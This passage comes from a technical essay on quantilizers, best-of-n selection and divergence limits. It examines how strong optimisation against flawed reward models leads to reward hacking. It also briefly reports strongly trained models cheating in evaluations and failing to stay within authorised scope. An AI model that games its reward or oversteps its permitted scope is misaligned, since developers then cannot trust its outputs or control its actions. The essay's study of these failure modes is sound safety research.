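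The improvement came from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts people would, like a quantilizer with q = 1. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. This amounts to a vote among the players in the data. Weak players often find the right move, and their blunders differ, so no single blunder gets many votes.

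Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best person in its data, because its result is the average of the results of everyone in the data. In the experiments with a ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature almost to 0 raised the average estimated chance of winning per position from 37.8% to 40.0%. The chance changed little in most positions, and much of the gain came from a few where a blunder would have reduced it sharply. The model also chose a strong chess engine's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

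The researchers attribute the failure at the 1500 ceiling to a lack of variety in players' choices. When most players make the same mistake, a vote among them can't correct it. The researchers measured how much choices differed in common positions and found less variation in the data with higher ceilings.

Low temperature and quantilization can have opposite effects on the same human policy. The shop clerk from the earlier example apologises more than half the time, so a system that copies her at a very low temperature always apologises, while a 0.2-quantilizer never just apologises.

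Lowering the temperature helps avoid rare mistakes, whereas quantilizing can make them more common. If the clerk insults one customer in a thousand, lowering the temperature removes the insults, but a 0.2-quantilizer could make them up to five times as common if they scored well. However, a low temperature makes common harms more frequent, so it is not a general way to make an imitator safe. If 60% of drivers break the speed limit on a certain road, a system that copies the most common behaviour will always speed there.

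Voting can also achieve less than selection by a score, because it will never choose a brilliant move that only one player in a thousand would find. A quantilizer can choose that move if the score ranks it highly. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

The probabilities still multiply over a long game. If the model's most likely move has a probability of 50% at each of 38 moves, always playing it makes the resulting sequence about 270 billion times more likely than it is under the model. Each move looks ordinary, but people rarely play a whole game without an unusual move.

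### Learning from people with different knowledge

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text that simulated experts wrote about an invented world, so that they could control what each expert knew.

The first way is the vote described above. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

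Voting fails when most people share the same misconception, but a model can still do well if, as Cunningham argued, people mainly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about chemistry, and a chemist is the reverse. If 90% of the text on each subject comes from the person who understands it, a model that imitates the text is right 90% of the time on both. Either expert alone would be right on half the questions, so the model does better than both even at q = 1.

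The last way is to combine facts that no single expert has all of. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both might work out the birthplace of the company's founder. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when combining facts is a simpler solution than memorising every answer. In all three cases, the experts must be sufficiently varied.

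These results concern simulated experts who answer factual questions and make much more regular errors than real people do. The results support the claim that an imitator can outperform the individuals it imitates, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

### When winning isn't everything

In chess, winning is the whole aim, so the proxy utility and the true value are almost the same. With no hidden harm, the 1/q bound is zero for any q, and the best policy is to maximise. The chess and Go experiments therefore show that a system can be more capable than its human model while staying similar to it, but they can't show how harm changes with stronger selection. Diplomacy is only slightly different, in that one of the experts suspected Diplodocus-High would be "quite unpleasant to play against", which the score doesn't measure.

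In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) used simulated control tasks in which a system can score well while behaving in ways people might dislike. They assume that demonstrators find their own behaviour acceptable, though it may be far from the best possible. Their system therefore tries to beat the demonstrations by some margin on each of several features, such as speed and tilt. If it succeeds, the demonstrator should accept the result however they weigh the features.

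One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. An existing method, T-REX, learned a single score from ranked demonstrations and then maximised it. It kept the pole up almost perfectly, averaging 199 on the task's main score, and the main version of the new method averaged 198. But T-REX moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrations did, which the main score didn't reflect. Shah and colleagues measured how often each system matched or beat a demonstration on every feature, relative to how often one demonstration did so against another. The result was 2.64 for the main version of the new method and 0.04 for T-REX.

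Most of the demonstrations came from imperfect computer programs, but the researchers also had inexperienced people land a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The people scored 173 on average, and their best landing scored 303. The main version of the method, which practised in the simulator, averaged 193 over three training runs, slightly above the human average but well below the best landing. Four other versions scored between −487 and 6. All five existing methods scored below zero, including a plain imitator that scored −75, far worse than the people it copied.

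The method protects against a different kind of error than quantilization does. It stops the system from sacrificing one listed feature to improve another, which a quantilizer may do if the proxy weights them wrongly. But it doesn't limit how unusual the system's actions are, so it doesn't protect against harms that the listed features don't measure. For example, a landing could be slower, steadier and more accurate than any person's and still blow dust over a nearby instrument, a harm nobody had thought to include.

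## Measurements on language models selected or trained away from their base

Carey's strictest pinball quantilizer had about four recordings to learn from. A language model can write thousands of answers to the same question, so researchers can select among them much more strictly. For questions with known answers, they can also check how good the selected answers really are.

### The base model and its score

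A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If people wrote the text it learned from, these probabilities are a rough human policy. Given a customer's complaint, its replies vary roughly as people's would. The match is inexact because the model blends many writers, makes mistakes that no writer would make, and may have learned from text by other AI systems. Developers have often also fine-tuned it to follow instructions. In the experiments below, the base is whichever model the researchers started from, so a limit on departure from the base is measured from that model, not from human behavior.

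The proxy utility usually comes from a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Developers typically train it on human judgements about which of two responses to the same request is better.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling, the method Jermyn considered, which draws n independent responses and keeps the best. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra samples bring diminishing returns.

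Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The system can return only a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a particular response at least once in n tries is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n can therefore make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, which is the same limit as for the quantilizer. As before, if hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base model's. This holds however the system chooses among its n samples.

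Below that limit, the two methods differ. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives a formula for the case where a system returns the least toxic of several samples. Rewritten for a score where higher is better, and assuming no ties, it says that a response which outscores a share u of the base's responses has a ratio of nu^(n−1). With 100 samples, the ratios are as follows:

| Where the response ranks under the base | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
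|---|---|---|
| Very top | 100 | 100 |
| 99.5th percentile | 61 | 100 |
| 98th percentile | 14 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.6 | 0 |

Best-of-100 returns a response from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For normally distributed scores, this lowers its average to 2.51 standard deviations above the base's, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no policy under the same limit on the ratio can get a higher proxy score than a quantilizer.

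However, best-of-100 has a lower KL divergence from the base than the quantilizer does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − 1 + 1/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. The quantilizer's is ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer with a divergence of only 3.6 nats has a q of about 0.027 and an average reward of 2.31 standard deviations. So best-of-100 gets more reward for the same average departure from the base, while a quantilizer gets more for the same worst-case ratio.

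Drawing 100 responses for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often build the selection into the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, rejection sampling, in which developers generate many responses, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the original model on them. It calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and lists Llama 2 Chat and an early Anthropic assistant as examples. If developers repeat the process, using each new model as the next base, each round multiplies the limit on how much more likely a response can become. Three rounds of best-of-10 can make a response up to 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. This limit is approximate, because a fine-tuned model doesn't exactly reproduce the responses it learned from.

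### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how selection can help at first and then do harm. A model has three possible outputs. Each has a true acceptability, the chance that it is good enough to use, and a spurious score for a feature that the reward model wrongly values. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% spurious score.

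| Output | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, the worst output, highest. Gans uses the example to study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, the trained model settles on C, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

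He doesn't consider quantilizers, but his numbers are enough to work out what one would do. The following figures are arithmetic from his example, not results in his paper:

| q | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes C's 2 percentage points and fills the other 48 with A, so it returns A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time. This removes B completely and adds little C. Below about q = 0.51, there is no more B to remove, so lowering q further only replaces A with C. Acceptability falls back to the base's level at q = 0.064 and is worse than the base's at smaller q. Best-of-n behaves similarly on these numbers. Its acceptability peaks at 0.844 with four samples and falls below the base's at 19.

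The reward rises throughout, so watching it alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Checking the reward model against ordinary outputs wouldn't either, because reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 in samples from the base model.

### Where the true reward peaks

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) answered questions by browsing the web and used best-of-n to choose its answers. To predict how people would rate those answers, OpenAI scored them with another reward model trained on separate data. The predictions were good for n up to 64, but OpenAI expected them to become too optimistic for large enough n, because hard selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrated.

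Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made this into a standard experiment in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people's real judgements, trained proxy models on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies while recording the gold score. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell. The 2024 survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* cites a finding from the same year that best-of-n can raise the reward about as much as reinforcement learning does, although the two depart from the base model in different ways.

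Khalaf and colleagues compare the fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the more responses a system draws, the more likely it is that the winner's proxy score is too high. In their toy example, proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true reward is proportional to x^12(1 − x), where x is the proxy score, so it peaks at about x = 0.92 and falls to zero at x = 1. The best-of-n column below uses their formula, and the quantilizer column applies the same true reward to an exact quantilizer.

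| Strength (n or 1/q) | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Best-of-n peaks equally at 12 and 13 samples and returns to its starting value at 156. The quantilizer has a higher peak, about 0.80 near q = 0.135, but declines sooner. At a strength of 100, it draws only from the top 1%, where the proxy is most misleading, while best-of-100 still takes over a third of its responses from the other 99%. A quantilizer is therefore not automatically safer than best-of-n at the same strength. Its advantage is a higher proxy score, which helps only while the proxy is reliable.

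Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that, as n rises, the expected true reward changes direction at most once. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 30th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.30 at n = 1, 0.02 at n = 10, 0.77 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This matters in practice because a developer who has found one peak may wrongly assume that there is no higher one at larger n, or that a rising curve did not fall at smaller n.

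Their experiments used small language models from the Pythia family. In one, a model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking among the highest-scoring summaries. As n increased to 1,000, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, from about n = 50 onward plain best-of-n did noticeably worse than a more cautious version.

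A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, and the researchers trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they flipped a quarter of the preferences in some training sets. Some proxies produced the familiar peak in the gold score. With others, selection lowered the gold score throughout, so the best policy was the base itself. Where the peak falls depends on the proxy, so no single n is safe for every system.

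### How much depends on the reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the peak with a two-part bound. The first part shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows in proportion to √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base's responses. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 60 samples include a correct answer about 95% of the time. Further samples mostly add chances to find a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

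The researchers tested this on school and university mathematics and university chemistry. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and compared accuracy with and without selection. The table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a percentage of each base model's accuracy. The reward models run from smallest to largest, and the margins are about one to two points.

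| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini | Llama-3-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | −4.4 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +11.5 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +27.4 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +30.5 | +63.7 |

The strength is 8,192 in every cell, or a q of about 0.00012. That much selection makes every base model worse with the weakest reward model, but makes Mistral-7B correct nearly two-thirds more often with the best. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the results for Mistral-7B range from a 20% fall to a 133% rise. These results count against the rule that a small q means low quality, since the same q can be harmful or very useful depending on the score used for selection.

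These experiments provide much less evidence about hidden harm. The mathematics experiments checked only whether answers were correct, and those that used a gold reward model would miss any harm that the model's score doesn't reflect. Both kinds of experiment also report averages, so a disaster once in a million uses would barely affect the curves.

### Choosing how hard to select

If the curve has a peak, the developer can avoid the decline by stopping there. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a set of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the best n. The developer needs the true scores only once, for calibration, and could get them from a more expensive reward model. HedgeTune then looks for the point where selecting slightly harder would no longer raise the average true reward.

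Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson are gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly the scores matter, from ignoring them to always taking the best. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of samples at random from one request to the next. For evenly spread scores, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Both methods return one of their own samples, so by the earlier argument the probability ratio is at most n for soft best-of-n and at most the average number of samples for Best-of-Poisson.

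In the experiment with the top 5% of the ranking reversed, a well-chosen temperature raised the expected reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n, starting at roughly 50 samples. But calibration works only for errors that appear in the calibration set. In Gans's example, a sample of 30 outputs has a 55% chance of not including C. The reward looks perfect on such a sample, so a developer would conclude that more selection is always better.

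Another problem is that the best available response may still be bad. An ordinary reward model only ranks responses, so best-of-n and quantilizers always return something. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model on choices in which raters can also reject every candidate. Rejection has a reward of zero, and a response with a negative reward falls below the standard for that request, which would be higher for a factual question than for creative writing. This helps when the reward model scores all the poor candidates below zero, but not when it overrates one of them.

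### Why a KL limit is a weaker safeguard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its base. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while a few responses become vastly more likely. The table shows the highest probability that three kinds of limit would each allow for a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, when each limit is set to the value a 0.01-quantilizer reaches.

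| Limit | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% |
| Probability ratio of 100 | 0.01% |

The quantilizer satisfies all three, so it never gives the response more than a 0.01% chance. But another system with the same KL divergence could choose it more than a third of the time. So a developer who knows only the KL divergence knows little about the risk of rare responses.

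How much this matters depends on how rare very large errors in the proxy are. They are much rarer if the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, than if they are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. They also prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base, which they define as catastrophic Goodhart.

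For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², which is a heavy tail. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. If a policy returns such a response once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves like the base, its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. The KL penalty is small because it depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy makes these responses, and the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21.

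A 0.01-quantilizer would return these responses at most once in ten billion times, because the limit on the ratio keeps rare responses rare. Heavy-tailed errors can still weaken it, though. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the top of the ranking consists largely of ordinary responses that the proxy overrates, so strong selection may bring little real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which is somewhat reassuring about the models they examined. But they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them.

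### A limit based on the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the two. It averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so a ratio of a billion costs far more than it would under KL. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to guarantee a certain amount of true reward when the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r under the base policy:

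(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where each σ is the standard deviation under the base. In words, the proxy's gain counts in the system's favour, and the penalty grows with the distance from the base and with the proxy's unreliability. If r = 1, the penalty disappears and any gain in the proxy is a real gain.

In Gans's example, r is 0.88. Applying the formula to each quantilizer gives these values (again arithmetic rather than published results):

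| q | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed acceptability | Actual acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.834 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.796 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 0.699 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.370 | 0.400 |

The guarantee is very close to the truth here, and it correctly shows that q = 0.5 improves on the base while q = 0.05 may not. However, it depends on knowing r. If a sample missed output C, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would then allow any amount of selection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, describes a training penalty that also depends on r, so the system must stay closer to the base when the correlation is weaker.

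For a quantilizer, the chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1, so the penalty in this formula grows roughly as the square root of the strength. Taylor's bound on hidden harm grows in proportion to the strength. The bounds differ because Taylor assumes a known average harm under the base policy, while the chi-squared bound uses the average squared error under that policy, which gives large errors much more weight.

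Which bound is tighter depends on how the errors are distributed. If every response has a small error of 1, Taylor's bound limits the expected error at q = 0.01 to 100, and the chi-squared bound limits it to 10. But suppose one response in a million does harm of 1,000 and the rest do none. The average harm is then 0.001 and the root mean square is 1, so at q = 0.01 Taylor's bound is 0.1 and the chi-squared bound is 10, a hundred times weaker. A quantilizer satisfies both bounds, but a system with only a chi-squared limit lacks the stronger guarantee against rare disasters.

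In the four tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty limited the exploitation of flawed scores better than the usual KL penalty on actions did. In the language-model test, only the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence made a difference, because a model doesn't influence which prompts it receives. The traffic test shows why staying near the base helps. The system that exploited its score made cars stop indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do, so a policy that must stay close to human driving is unlikely to learn to do this.

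Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism applies the same penalty when choosing among samples. It discards responses below a cut-off and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds the cut-off. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one setting discards the bottom 80% and gives the best response a factor of 10. A quantilizer would give all responses above its cut-off the same factor as each other. With a KL penalty, the factor grows exponentially with the reward.

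They prove that this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee for a given reward-model error, and that the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. The guarantee for best-of-n does weaken, and it can be worse even at the ideal n. If the typical error is 0.01, the loss from best-of-n at the ideal n is on the order of 0.01^(2/3), or about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the new method, ignoring constants.

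The improvement in practice was smaller. With the weakest reward model, the method turned Mistral-7B's 12.1% fall on the school problems into a 4.2% rise. With the best reward model, it reduced a 63.7% gain to 53.2%. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers chose its best setting but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 samples. With a well-chosen n, the two did about equally well. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because their tasks have only right and wrong answers. If a model is right 5% of the time, making every correct answer 20 times as likely is ideal, and best-of-n comes close to that. They expect a clearer difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof.

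### Models trained hard by reinforcement learning

Developers also train the strongest current models directly to earn rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. Reports on these models give some idea of what strong optimisation does outside controlled experiments.

The reports are mixed. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That same month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as low, though it was assessing its own model.

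None of these models is a quantilizer or has a q that we could compare with the others'. Their capability, training and tests also changed together. A more capable model can find ways to cheat that a weaker one would miss, a different training method can make it more or less likely to use them, and a more thorough test can catch behaviour that earlier tests didn't detect. The reports therefore show that strongly optimised models can misbehave, but not how much of the misbehaviour comes from the strength of the optimisation.

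## Whether confidence in alignment should fall as the quantile shrinks

### The copy argument

Averages over thousands of responses don't settle Byrnes's second question, partly because people disagree about what would make a quantilizer aligned. In the comments under his post, he suggested that alignment comes in grades. An algorithm has good alignment if it helps a person work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done alone, and even better alignment if it pursues the person's preferences as a whole. He thought a sure path to the lower grade would be fantastic progress, partly because alignment researchers could then use such systems to work toward the higher one.

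When a commenter asked whether anything lies between imitators and more ambitious systems, Byrnes gave the quantilizer as an example. He argued that if an exact copy of your mind is aligned with you, a quantilizer of your policy should be too. He suspected that he and the commenter disagreed only about terminology.

Calling the copy aligned is mostly reasonable. A copy of you would compete with you for some things, such as your house and your job, but one that only answers complaints in your shop has little to compete for.

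Putting the quantilizer in the same category is harder to defend. Suppose a clerk is often tempted to promise a customer a gift that doesn't exist, and gives in one time in a thousand. Her conscience stops her the other 999 times, and an exact copy of her would have the same conscience. A quantilizer has only the one-in-a-thousand probability, which it can multiply by up to 1/q if false promises score well.

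The argument also implies that every quantilizer is aligned, including the one that commits the shopkeeper's fraud every time. It relies on a small difference never changing the category, but a quantilizer with q = 0.99 barely differs from the copy, one with q = 0.98 barely differs from that, and so on down to one in a billion. It makes more sense to treat alignment as a matter of degree, as Byrnes already does in asking about confidence.

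### A slightly lucky human

The commenter replied that a quantilizer is safe when it acts like a slightly lucky human, but that if it selects too strongly, it becomes an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like behaviours serve its purposes. The commenter added that even weak selection might cause this if the system selects again at every step, though Kosoy's scheme avoids the problem by having the person judge each short stretch.

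We can put a number on "slightly lucky." Suppose an observer initially thinks a choice is equally likely to have come from the person or from a q-quantilizer. Seeing the choice can raise the odds that it came from the quantilizer by at most a factor of 1/q. At q = 0.5, the odds after one choice are at most two to one, so it looks like a choice the person might make with a little luck. At q = 0.001, one choice can raise the odds to a thousand to one, as can ten choices in a row at q = 0.5.

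Some quantilizers resemble an unaligned intelligence more than others. If the score counts polite words, hard selection produces extremely polite letters but nothing that resembles a purpose. If the score accurately predicts profits over the next ten years, the system steers toward profit much as a capable planner would, although it can use only moves the person might have made. The danger therefore depends both on q and on how far ahead and how accurately the score predicts outcomes.

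### Aligned in which circumstances, and in what sense

Armstrong's remark that alignment depends on circumstances and power also applies to people, and so to an exact copy of a person. A clerk may be entirely trustworthy at the complaints desk but less so with access to the company's bank account. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to follow instructions and accept correction. He thinks an AI needs to be corrigible on the tasks people actually give it and at its current level of capability, not in every conceivable situation.

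A human policy is least helpful in situations that nobody has faced. Suppose an AI's next action will decide which of two new AI designs the world adopts. One proposal from a forum debate is that the AI should act like a well-motivated personal assistant, explaining the options to people and asking them to choose. A quantilizer will do this reliably only if the person it imitates often asks for help and asking scores well.

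Another commenter on Byrnes's post wanted to reserve the word "aligned" for systems that share human values, so only Byrnes's higher grade would qualify. Corrigibility might help people reach alignment later, provided that whoever controls the system keeps their own values in the meantime, but it wouldn't itself be alignment. On this view, a quantilizer that selects by an incomplete score isn't aligned at any q, so shrinking q doesn't change how confident we should be in its alignment.

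*What is it to solve the alignment problem* deliberately sets a lower standard, under which people could solve the problem by controlling superintelligent systems and getting the work they want from them, even if the systems don't share their values. The essay argues that a richer notion of alignment is partly unclear and partly too ambitious, because it quickly leads to the problem of building an AI that deserves unlimited power.

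The lower standard seems more useful for someone deciding whether to switch a system on. But the values-only view explains why small q is a problem. If a system fully shared people's values, it would rank actions by U − c, the proxy utility minus the hidden cost, and shrinking q would then be an improvement.

Byrnes's standard for good alignment, "nothing more dangerous than the person would have done", is ambiguous for a quantilizer. If it refers to the kinds of action the system takes, every quantilizer with an exact base meets it, because such a quantilizer takes only actions the person might take. If it refers to expected harm, only pure imitation is certain to meet it.

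### A number for confidence

The 1/q bound is a theorem, but using it requires knowing k, the human's expected hidden cost, and any figure for k is a judgement. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple way to choose q, dividing the expected error under the trusted distribution by the level of risk one accepts, but asks how anyone would estimate either number. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which has quantilizers evaluate one another, offers no better way to estimate how hard they should select.

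Suppose a hidden cost of 1 means the ruin of a family business, and the owner will tolerate an expected hidden cost of 0.001 for a year's plan. Her best guess is that k is one in a million, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. More precisely, log10 k follows a normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1. The bound is good enough if k/q is at most 0.001, and the probability of this is

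Φ(3 + log10 q),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Each tenfold cut in q moves the owner one standard deviation closer to trouble.

The middle column of the table gives this probability. The last column applies if she also assigns a 90% probability to harm being unrelated to the score, which would leave expected harm at k, and a 10% probability to the worst case.

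| q | Confidence if harm follows the worst case | Confidence if the worst case has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 94.9% |
| 0.0001 | 16% | 91.5% |

Putting her best guess for k into the rule from *Embedded Agency* gives q = 0.001, at which the bound has no better than a 50% chance of sufficing. To be 95% sure that it suffices, she needs a q of at least 0.044, and to be 99% sure, at least 0.21. If she instead wants the average hidden cost, across all possible values of k, to stay below 0.001, she needs a q of at least 0.014, because high values pull the average k up to about 14 times her best guess.

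The actual harm may be far below what the guarantee allows, so the 16% chance in the middle column that the guarantee suffices doesn't imply an 84% chance of intolerable harm. In the last column, confidence never drops below about 90%, however small q gets. Whether confidence should fall steeply therefore depends mainly on how likely the harmful actions are to be among the high-scoring ones.

Power affects the calculation through k. If the system may also propose borrowing against the owner's house, her best guess for k might rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. At q = 0.1, her confidence in the bound then falls from 97.7% to 50%. Selecting a hundred times harder without the new power would lower her confidence by the same amount, which is one way to make Armstrong's point precise.

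### When selecting harder reduces harm

In the original example, the fraud was the shopkeeper's most profitable plan. Suppose instead that the fraud is the plan with a profit of 50, and the other 99 plans are honest.

| q | Plans kept | Expected hidden cost | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 0.51 | 50 to 100 | 19.6 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 51 to 100 | 0 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 91 to 100 | 0 | 95.5 |
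| 0.01 | 100 only | 0 | 100 |

Mild selection nearly doubles the risk of fraud, but slightly stronger selection eliminates it. Someone who chose q = 0.51 because a slightly lucky human seemed safest would have picked almost the worst value. The 1/q bound holds throughout, but at q = 0.01 it allows a hidden cost of 1,000 when the actual cost is zero.

If, as far as anyone knows, the fraud is equally likely to be any of the 100 plans, the expected hidden cost is 10 at every q, but the distribution of that cost changes. At q = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the system has excluded the fraud and a 10% chance that the expected cost is 100. At q = 0.01, there is a 99% chance of no fraud and a 1% chance of certain fraud. As q shrinks, an observer should therefore be more confident that the system is harmless, but expect more harm if it isn't.

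An AI Alignment Forum contributor sketched how proxy scores and hidden costs might be related. In a favourable case, most high-scoring actions have low costs and only the most extreme ones have high costs. If q is too large, it lets in mediocre actions, and if it is too small, it leaves only high-cost ones, but an intermediate q works well. In an unfavourable case, every high-scoring action has a high cost, so quantilizing can't help. The contributor blamed this on a terrible choice of proxy.

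A proxy can also favour safety directly. Suppose a nurse checks the label twice for 80% of the doses she gives. She makes an error in one dose in 10,000 when she checks twice and one in 1,000 when she doesn't, or 2.8 per 10,000 overall. A quantilizer with q = 0.8 and a score that rewards the second check would make only one error per 10,000, using only her own behaviour. But if every extra check raises the score, the top 1% could consist of occasions when she checked the label six times and the patient got the medicine late, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose only from those.

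### What would justify trusting the score

Gans's three outputs showed that a score can track quality well across ordinary behaviour and still mislead at the top of the ranking. Inspecting the top-ranked behaviour directly therefore gives more relevant evidence.

If inspectors find no harm in 10,000 random human actions, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000, so the upper bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 3%. If they instead find no harm in 10,000 actions drawn from the top 1%, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to the quantilizer itself. This is a hundred times tighter for the same amount of inspection, but someone has to score about a million actions to find 10,000 in the top 1%.

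Inspecting the top 1% also helps when the designer next increases the quantilizer's strength. The top 0.1% is a tenth of the top 1%, so moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 can raise the harm rate to at most ten times the rate the inspectors established. The old bound would have allowed up to a thousand times the human's rate.

Inspectors can find only harms they recognise, so they need information that the score lacks. They could get it by following up patients a year later or asking a specialist who doesn't know how the actions ranked. Their results also apply only to situations like the ones they inspected.

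Another approach is to limit what the score can reward. The same contributor suggested asking for a single paperclip, giving no credit for more, and leaving suitable machinery nearby so that there is at least one safe, easy way to make it. If there is one, there are probably many similar ones. Suppose half of a person's attempts get the maximum score, and the quantilizer chooses among ties in the person's own proportions. Lowering q below 0.5 then changes nothing, because all of those attempts tie for the top score. No action becomes more than twice as likely as it is for the person.

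This works only if the scores are exactly tied. A system that ranks plans by their probability of success will still rank a 99.99% chance of a paperclip above a 99.9% chance, and it may find unusual ways to raise the probability further. The designer could treat all plans above 99% as equal, but this would make the system slightly less reliable.

### Gradual decline or sudden failure

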